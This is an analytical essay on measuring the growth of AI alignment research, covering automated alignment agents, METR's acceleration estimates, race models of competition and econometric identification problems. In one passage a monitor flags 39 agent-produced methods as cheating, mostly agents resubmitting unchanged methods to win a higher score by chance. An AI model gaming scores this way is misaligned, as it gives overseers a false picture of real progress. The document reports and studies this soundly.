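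Each method's score was the geometric mean, across three to five benchmarks, of the fraction of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. A method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by fixing one test and ignoring the others. The best methods reduced all ten failures, and worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

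Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents because the researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and no chance to improve it after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. A full run of five agents costs $960 in model use, at about $4 an hour per agent, before paying for chips, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200.

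The experiment also shows that counting people or papers could measure this kind of work badly. The agents produced 1,601 methods and wrote each one up as a short paper with an abstract, related work and at least five references. That is more papers than the Tracker found in any year, yet the project will probably appear in a conference count as a single paper with three authors. Counting all 1,601 would not be a sensible measure of progress either, since many of the methods were similar. On sycophancy, for example, 98% relied on the same basic technique. A monitor also flagged 39 methods (2.4%) for cheating, mostly because an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

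In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of a slightly stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, this early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released version, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. The trial measured only the same ten failures, so it doesn't show that Sonnet 5 could replace the people who do that training.

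All of this depends on having a score to improve. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) distinguishes three kinds of work: empirical research, which suits current AI best; conceptual research on what alignment should aim for and how to measure it; and making a particular system more aligned. Chen and colleagues' agents did some empirical research and a good deal of work on making a particular system more aligned, and people had already chosen the failures and benchmarks.

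AI seems to be worse at choosing what to work on. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced safety researchers scored research proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers had strong preferences. Baig and colleagues estimate that a human researcher would agree with these preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. With 92 pairs, the margin of error on the 60% is about 10 percentage points, so the model was clearly worse than the estimate for people and may have been little better than chance. Claude wrote all the proposals, so the test doesn't show how well models judge proposals written by people.

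Two other benchmarks suggest that the weakness lies in particular parts of research. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts a fixed problem and measured how efficiently they designed experiments to solve it. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much experimental compute as the best expert to reach the same score. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals with papers that people in the same fields later published. The models chose similar topics and methods but rarely the same concrete approaches. Expert reviewers rated the models' proposals furthest below the human papers on expected success.

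People may spend more of their time choosing problems and checking results as AI runs more of the experiments. Checking could then limit useful output. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research includes many tasks whose results people can't easily judge, and that automated work on them could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. A count of papers or completed experiments would include this flawed work as output.

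### Dividing the credit between AI and computing power

If output grows faster than staff, some of the extra growth may come from AI and some from compute. The most detailed attempt to separate them concerns Anthropic's work on making models more capable, not its alignment research. METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's records and interviewed about 15 employees. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

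Even the doubling is uncertain, with estimates ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. The estimate falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Readers can't check most of the reasoning behind the 80%. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

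Doubling the pace of progress could require a much larger increase in research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons that models improve through both better methods and more training compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments doesn't speed up either, the two- to threefold increase has to be squared, so labour must rise four- to ninefold. Cotra raises the estimate to about tenfold because ideas get harder to find. But if compute for experiments rose in step with labour, two to three times as much of each would be enough at first. The estimate of what AI contributed to each researcher's work therefore depends on a compute figure that outsiders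 don't have.

Counting what researchers produce doesn't settle how fast the field is growing. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, points out that research output didn't necessarily grow eightfold, since coding is only part of the job. Assuming the code was as good and concise as before, Kwa concluded that coding agents had at least doubled each researcher's effective output, though others at METR disagreed.

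In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts that progress sped up but disputes the 80% figure. Once AI lets researchers test more ideas, a company has good reason to give them more compute for those tests. METR ruled out growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but training compute is different from the compute that researchers use for experiments.

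To divide the credit, Tadepalli uses a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard economic formula for combining two inputs:

$$\text{output} \propto \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{compute}^{0.45}$$

The exponents are an assumption, which Tadepalli took from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. Suppose a team of 100 hires nobody, AI makes each person's labour go four times as far, and the company gives the team four times as much compute. Output then rises by a factor of

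$$4^{0.55} \times 4^{0.45} \approx 2.14 \times 1.87 \approx 4$$

The headcount hasn't changed, so a staff count would show no growth. It is also unclear how much of the increase is due to AI, as the next table shows.

| Way of dividing the credit | AI | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Add AI first, then compute | 38% | 62% |
| Add compute first, then AI | 71% | 29% |
| Compare logarithms, so order doesn't matter | 55% | 45% |
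| Credit AI with the compute too, because the company added it in response to AI | 100% | 0% |

Adding AI first raises output from 1 to 2.14, a gain of 1.14 out of a total of 3. Adding it second raises output from 1.87 to 4, a gain of 2.13. Tadepalli uses the logarithmic split. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, reports that this split divides METR's 80% into 44 percentage points for AI and 36 for research compute, leaving 20% unexplained.

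The split assumes that compute grew as much as effective labour. If compute grew less because extra chips were expensive or slow to arrive, AI accounts for more of the combined effect. In the example, AI's share would be 80% if compute had grown by about 53% instead of quadrupling. Tadepalli thinks such a small increase is implausible a year into the acceleration, because allocating compute is among the most important decisions a frontier lab makes. This argument from incentives is reasonable, but a record of Anthropic's research compute would be better evidence. METR saw internal data that Tadepalli didn't. Barlark reports that Tadepalli allows that METR may have credited AI with the effects of the added compute, in which case much of the disagreement is about how to attribute those effects.

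The same formula roughly shows how far headcounts can mislead for different kinds of alignment research. With these exponents, adding 27% more people alone would raise output by only 14%, while the team in the example quadrupled its output without hiring anyone. An experimental group that tunes models against benchmarks could come close to that gain. A theorist who needs almost no compute, and whose work current AI can't judge well, gains much less from either input, so the number of theorists remains a fairly good guide to how much theory gets done.

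## Whether the effect of competition can be separated from growth in AI investment

Alignment research grew in years when more companies were competing to build frontier models and investment in AI was rising rapidly. Any claim that competition helped or hurt the field depends on something nobody has observed, which is how much alignment research there would have been if fewer companies had competed but total investment in AI had been the same.

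Suppose companies spend $100 billion a year on AI. If 3% of that would go to alignment with two companies competing, but only 2% with five, the added competition reduces alignment spending by $1 billion a year. Alignment spending could still be many times what it was in 2020.

Holding investment fixed leaves out part of competition's effect, because rivalry probably attracts money. In the dispute over RLHF, one critic blamed ChatGPT for starting a race between Google and Microsoft that drew in billions of dollars. If some of that money paid for alignment teams, competition increased alignment research by increasing investment. A regulator considering a merger should care about the total effect, including the part that comes through investment. Holding investment fixed addresses the narrower question of whether dividing the same money among more rivals changes how much of it goes to alignment.

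### How rivalry could reduce safety work

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety precautions, *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). The team with the highest capability minus *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where teams don't care who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

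Suppose the teams don't know how capable anyone is, including themselves. If one team cuts its precautions by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing to an equally careful rival, so it gains ε*se*/μ. The cost is an extra risk ε of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which have a probability of 1/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

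$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams take complete precautions. When μ and *e* both equal 1, two teams each choose a precaution level of 0.5 and five teams each choose 0.2, so going from two teams to five raises the risk of disaster from 50% to 80%.

But adding teams doesn't always increase the risk. The next table uses the formulas from *Racing to the Precipice* with an enmity of 0.5. When μ is 5, capability matters much more than cutting corners.

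| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about capabilities | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

If teams know only their own capability and μ is 5, five teams are safer than two. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

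The model is about precautions, which aren't the same as alignment research. It also doesn't hold investment fixed, because each new team adds its own capability instead of taking a share of a fixed budget. And it treats every precaution as a handicap. If a fraction *k* of what a team loses through its precautions is instead recovered through a better product, the formula becomes *s* = μ/((1 − *k*)*en*). With five teams and μ and *e* equal to 1, precautions rise from 0.2 to 0.4 if *k* is 0.5, and are complete if *k* is 0.8. So the model's pessimistic result about competition depends heavily on the assumption that safety has little commercial value.

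### How rivalry could increase it

Some safety work clearly has commercial value. Customers want models that follow instructions and don't delete their files. Competing companies have more reason to provide this than a monopolist would, because customers can switch to a rival if one company's models are unreliable.

More companies also means more employers. If every frontier lab needs at least 20 people to test and align its own models, five labs would employ at least 100, compared with at least 40 at two labs. Some of the extra people would repeat one another's work, so headcounts would rise faster than knowledge. But researchers could also move to another lab if their employer neglected safety, as Leike did when he left OpenAI for Anthropic.

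A market open to new companies can let in founders who care more about safety than those already in it. Anthropic makes a version of this argument in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks, warning that responsible developers who fell behind would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic also commits to making a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at similar or lower cost. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund welcome this commitment as support for a "race to the top".

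Companies may also compete to be seen as cautious. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose when the company announced in November 2026 that it had delayed its next model. Investors may have been rewarding caution, but one price movement in a newly listed share is weak evidence of that. They could have been reacting to something else in the announcement, or have taken the delay as a sign that the next model would be very powerful.

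These benefits mostly concern problems that customers or investors notice. Competition could therefore increase research on making AI agents reliable while reducing research on systems that don't exist yet. The overall effect might be positive if alignment research is defined broadly and negative if it is defined narrowly.

### What economists know about competition and innovation

Economists have asked a similar question about innovation in general for decades. In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Aghion, Bloom and colleagues studied 311 firms in 17 British industries between 1973 and 1994. They measured competition by profit margins, with lower margins indicating stronger competition, and innovation by patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. Innovation rose with competition up to a point and then fell. They estimated the peak at a margin of about 5% of sales.

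Their explanation is that competition affects close rivals and laggards differently. When two firms have equally good technology, competition keeps their profits low, and either can escape it by innovating. A firm that is behind has less reason to innovate, because competition would take away much of the profit from catching up. Strong competition therefore makes close rivals quicker to pull ahead and laggards slower to catch up. More industries end up with a leader and a laggard, so past a certain point, further competition reduces innovation.

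Later studies disagree about the shape of the relationship between competition and innovation. Griffith and Van Reenen (2021), in *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation*, review one study that found a negative relationship in American data and another that found a positive one in Spanish data. They also describe research showing that innovation increased after the American government broke up the telephone company AT&T, and a study of American cartels that found more innovation while the cartels operated than after the authorities suppressed them. They judge that the upside-down U has held up reasonably well and that the relationship is more often positive than negative.

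The leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so they seem to be the kind of close rivals that competition should push to innovate. We should therefore expect more research on whatever customers will pay for, but not necessarily on preventing catastrophes, because a company suffers only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe and its rivals benefit from its precautions. This means we can't tell from economic theory whether competition increases or reduces alignment research.

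### Splitting growth into size and share

Safety papers would have become more numerous even if safety had stayed the same small part of machine learning. Silva and Oduro found 34 safety papers among 6,946 accepted conference papers in 2020, and 1,282 among 20,160 in 2025. The increase is the growth of the conferences multiplied by the growth of safety's share:

$$\frac{1{,}282}{34} \approx 37.7 \approx 2.9 \times 13.0$$

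On a logarithmic scale this becomes 3.63 = 1.07 + 2.56, so the growth of the conferences accounts for 29% of the rise and safety's growing share of their papers accounts for the other 71%. Ethics papers went from 318 to 1,213, and the growth of the conferences accounts for 80% of that rise on the same scale.

Logarithms are useful here because the growth in safety's share and the growth of the conferences multiply each other. If safety's share hadn't changed, there would have been 99 safety papers in 2025, an increase of 65. If the conferences hadn't grown, there would have been 442, an increase of 408. These increases add up to 473, but the actual increase was 1,248. The other 775 papers come from the combination of a larger share and larger conferences.

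It would be a mistake to treat the 29% as the effect of investment and the 71% as the effect of competition. The 29% comes from the number of accepted papers, which grew much more slowly than the money going into frontier AI. Safety papers increased eightfold between 2023 and 2025, and general growth can account for a minority of that increase or more than all of it, depending on the yardstick:

| Yardstick for general growth | Increase | Part of the eightfold rise explained |
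|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted at the ten conferences, 2023 to 2025 | 1.9-fold | 30% |
| Capital spending by the largest cloud companies since GPT-4's release in March 2023 | 4-fold | 67% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, start of 2024 to start of 2026 | 14-fold | more than 100% |

The capital spending figure is from Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), published in June, and the revenue figures are from Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). The periods match only roughly, and revenue isn't investment, but the comparison shows how much the choice of measure matters. Safety research could have taken a rapidly growing share of machine-learning papers while growing more slowly than the companies whose models it studies.

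### Other causes of growth

Philanthropic and government funding grew over the same years. In 2023 Britain put £100 million into the taskforce that became the UK AI Security Institute. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, invited proposals for technical AI safety research and expected to spend about $40 million on them. That July the UK institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research that grew from about £15 million to £27 million by February 2026.

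These announcements cover money available over different periods, so they can't be combined into a growth rate. They do show that the funding is small next to what companies spend. Anthropic alone may have spent $150 million to $300 million on safety compute in the third quarter of 2026.

Small grants can matter more outside the companies, but only 120 of about 2,300 safety papers at the three main machine-learning conferences, or 5%, credit Open Philanthropy. The next most-credited philanthropic funder is named in 10. Without 5% of the 2025 safety papers in Silva and Oduro's count, the 38-fold increase would have been about 36-fold. Philanthropy's indirect effect may be larger, since funders also pay to train researchers who later publish without a grant.

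Researchers also had more to study as models became more capable. They could hardly test whether a language model deceives its users before such models could hold a conversation. Academics can also work on nearly current models, because the best models with downloadable weights have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI.

Public concern grew along with investment. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #86*, describe a statement led by the centre about the risks Anthropic is taking. It has more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates, and appeared the day before Anthropic's initial public offering, which raised more than $81 billion.

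Competition may be behind some of these other causes. A government might set up a safety institute because it is worried about a race, and a trailing company might release its model's weights to win users from the leader. Adjusting for government funding and downloadable models would then remove part of the effect that researchers want to measure. Without the adjustment, they would credit competition with research that would have happened anyway. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, nearly half of the fund's growth between July 2025 and February 2026. It is hard to say whether that money counts as government funding, philanthropy or competition for a good reputation.

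### Why a yearly series can't decide

It would be hard to estimate both effects at once from yearly figures for safety papers, investment and the number of competing companies, because investment and competition rose together.

Suppose investment doubles every year for six years while the number of frontier labs goes 2, 3, 4, 6, 6, 8. The correlation between the number of labs and the logarithm of investment is 0.98. Suppose also that safety papers grow by 107% a year, the average rate in Silva and Oduro's data. It could be that each doubling of investment roughly doubles the number of papers and competition has no effect, or that each additional lab increases the number of papers by 82% and investment has no effect. The first explanation fits these invented figures exactly, and the second accounts for 97% of the variation. Real data would be far too noisy to show which is right.

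If two of the eight labs closed and the others took over their investment, the number of safety papers wouldn't change under the first explanation but would fall by 70% under the second.

Statisticians measure this problem with the variance inflation factor. For two causes with correlation *r*, it is

$$\frac{1}{1 - r^2} = \frac{1}{1 - 0.98^2} \approx 25$$

The variance of each estimated effect is 25 times what it would be if the causes were uncorrelated, so the margin of error is about five times as wide. Offsetting this loss of precision would take about 25 times as much data, or 150 years instead of six. Monthly figures would add data points, but they would mostly repeat the same two upward trends.

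Using year-to-year changes would weaken the correlation, but there would be only five of them, and papers appear some months after the events that prompted them. If a rival's entry affects papers after one year in some subfields and two in others, five changes are too few to detect the effect.

The 0.98 also depends on how one measures competition. Epoch AI found that the gap between the best closed models and the best downloadable ones widened slightly between October 2025 and spring 2026. By that measure, competition from downloadable models eased a little while investment kept rising. Measures that sometimes move against investment are more useful for separating its effect from that of competition, but a researcher free to choose among several measures might find whatever result they expected.

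### Before and after a new rival

A sudden change in competition might reveal more than a gradual one. Obvious candidates are the founding of Anthropic in 2021, the release of ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and the release of the R1 model by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025.

Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so its entry both added a competitor and moved safety researchers from one company to another. A researcher could partly correct for this by tracking individuals' employment histories. Anthropic's founders also cared unusually strongly about safety, so even a clear result would be weak evidence of what happens when an ordinary company starts competing. The field was tiny at the time, with an average of 63 safety papers a year at Silva and Oduro's ten conferences in 2021 and 2022, so one active research group could noticeably change the total.

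ChatGPT's release came before the largest jump in the data. Three conferences (AAAI, ICLR and ICML) published almost half of the papers accepted in 2023, and all three had closed to submissions by the end of January 2023. The first full year of papers written after ChatGPT was therefore 2024, when safety papers rose from 160 to 580. The timing fits an effect of ChatGPT very well, but that effect need not have come from competition. ChatGPT also brought in investment, alarmed the public, and gave researchers a capable model to attack and study. Britain set up its safety institute within a year of the release. Because one event set off all these changes, even more precise dates couldn't isolate the effect of competition.

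The release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 is a better candidate for separating the two, because investment was already growing fast and the main safety funders and institutes already existed. The growth of safety papers slowed from 263% in 2024 to 121% in 2025, but this isn't evidence that R1's release hurt the field. Just over half of the papers accepted in 2025 came from the same three conferences, all of which stopped taking submissions before R1's release or within days of it. Counting preprints would avoid this problem because they have exact dates.

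R1's weights were free to download, so it was a research tool as well as a competitor. Leaving out papers that study DeepSeek's own models would remove much of its effect as a research tool. The effect of investment is harder to remove, because spending kept growing after R1's release. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. The most useful evidence would be weekly records of how American companies divided their staff and compute in early 2025, before their budgets had time to change. Only the companies could reconstruct these records.

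### Companies under different pressure

Another approach is to compare a company that faces a new rival with one that doesn't. If the first company's safety share falls from 8% to 6% while the second's stays at 5%, the estimated effect of the rival is a fall of two percentage points. The second company shows how the first's safety share would have changed without the rival, including any effect of rising investment common to both.

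A suitable second company is hard to find because frontier labs sell similar products to the same customers. If the new rival also leads the second company to cut its safety share from 5% to 4%, the estimated effect shrinks to one percentage point, even though competition reduced safety work at both companies.

There are also too few companies. If one of five companies faces extra pressure, there is a one in five chance that its safety share will change the most by luck alone. Researchers usually want that chance to be one in twenty or lower. Aghion and colleagues had data on 17 industries over 22 years. The British and European governments changed competition in those industries at different times by selling state-owned companies, removing trade barriers and acting against monopolies, and the researchers had little reason to think these policies were responses to how much firms were innovating.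 Frontier AI is one industry, and nobody has yet changed the number of competitors for unrelated reasons.

A court-ordered break-up or a blocked merger would come closest to showing the effect of competition separately from that of growth in AI investment. The break-up of AT&T gave economists this kind of evidence, and a similar case in AI would be especially informative if the companies' total spending stayed about the same afterwards.

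The lack of data, at least, can be fixed. Anthropic's figure for safety compute covers a single week. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals. If several companies made such commitments and reported on them regularly, researchers could see which ones fell short of their commitments when a rival pulled ahead, though the data would still come from only a few companies.

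### AI ethics as a comparison group

A third design uses the growth in AI ethics papers to estimate how much the number of safety papers would have grown anyway. Between 2020 and 2025, safety papers increased 37.7-fold and ethics papers 3.8-fold, so safety grew about ten times as much. The comparison removes the effect of anything that influenced both fields equally, such as larger conferences or software that makes papers quicker to write.

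Subtracting the growth of ethics research from the growth of safety research doesn't isolate the effect of competition, because the two fields differ in many other ways. Safety received most of the new philanthropic and government money for preventing catastrophes, and safety papers depend more on capable language models to study. Companies that compete on product quality may also want research on bias, in which case competition increased both fields and the comparison leaves out part of its effect.

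Researchers may also have moved from ethics to safety. Suppose 200 of the safety papers from 2025 would otherwise have been ethics papers. Without the move, there would have been 1,082 safety papers and 1,413 ethics papers, and safety would have grown about seven times as much as ethics, instead of ten times as much. Each of these papers affects the comparison twice, because it raises the safety count and lowers the ethics count. Anyone with the data can correct for this by looking up what each author published earlier.

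The fields also publish in different places. About a third of ethics papers appear at three specialist conferences, compared with only 3% of safety papers. Restricting the comparison to the other seven conferences would make it fairer and probably narrow the gap a little, because the share of ethics papers appearing at those seven rose from 60% in 2020–2022 to 68% in 2023–2025. Even with both corrections, a comparison with ethics alone can't account for funding or the arrival of better models.

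Comparing topics within safety might be more revealing. If companies compete mainly on reliability, competition should increase research on training and protecting current models more than research on models that scheme against their developers. Silva and Oduro's data fits this prediction. Interpretability, red-teaming and alignment training make up 72% of the safety papers, while control, scheming and deception, dangerous-capability evaluations and biological risks together account for 28 papers, or 1.3%. Over time, the research also shifted from understanding models towards attacking and constraining them.

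But the same pattern would appear if competition had no effect. Academics can test a jailbreak on a public model with a standard benchmark, whereas studying scheming may require more capable models and experiments that are harder to design. Companies also publish some of their research on scheming on their own websites. A better test would check whether the topics with the most commercial value grew fastest after a new rival appeared, and whether that growth was larger at companies than at universities, which don't sell models.

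### What companies say about their competitors

No clean experiment is available, so the most direct evidence is what companies say about their own decisions. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safety measures in place. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". It also reports that the chief executives of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

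This is good evidence that competition affected a safety commitment, but competition wasn't the only reason Anthropic gave. According to Williams and Freund, the company also thought the old policy gave it an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, since doing so could trigger burdensome measures or a pause. They also note that Anthropic didn't lower any existing safeguards. The old policy already let the company relax its measures if competitors weren't taking similar ones, so the commitment was weaker than many people had thought.

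OpenAI has a similar clause. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), a blog post critical of the companies' policies, reports that OpenAI gave itself permission to lower its bar if a rival releases a model first. The clause shows that OpenAI expects competition to matter, but not that it has ever used the clause. Iowa Public Radio's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports on an outside review that found leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. The headline points to a lack of enforcement, which would make it easier to weaken commitments under any kind of pressure, including pressure from investors.

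Executives also have a reason to blame competitors, because doing so sounds better than saying the measures were expensive and supports a request for regulation that would bind everyone. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others push ahead with weak protections, "has not yet arisen". The change was a response to competition the company expected as much as to anything that had already happened.

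The policy does specify how competition should affect Anthropic's decisions. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a model that could do the work of large, top research teams, it commits to delaying development until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its close competitors have strong safety measures, it commits to delaying until its own are at least as good. It makes no such commitment for a close race against careless rivals. This resembles the race model, in which a comfortable lead lets a team be careful. Outsiders can check Anthropic's behaviour against these commitments.

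Anthropic's next major decision, by contrast, was to delay training. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in an essay presented as a sequel to his September call for a slowdown. A passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) says that Anthropic put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Amodei called this a very substantial delay in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. So a company can slow down in a close race even when its own policy doesn't require it.

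That doesn't show that competition encouraged the delay, since a monopolist might have waited longer. Nolan notes that Anthropic was facing growing criticism from people in AI safety who had once been its closest allies, and it had just sold shares to the public.

This testimony is mostly about whether to train a model, when to release it and how well to protect it. Such precautions and alignment research can move in opposite directions. A company that refuses to pause because it wants to stay at the frontier may also hire more alignment researchers to study the models it builds. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wrote that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. The number who moved, and the number still working on alignment a year later, would be better evidence of the field's size than the length of the delay.
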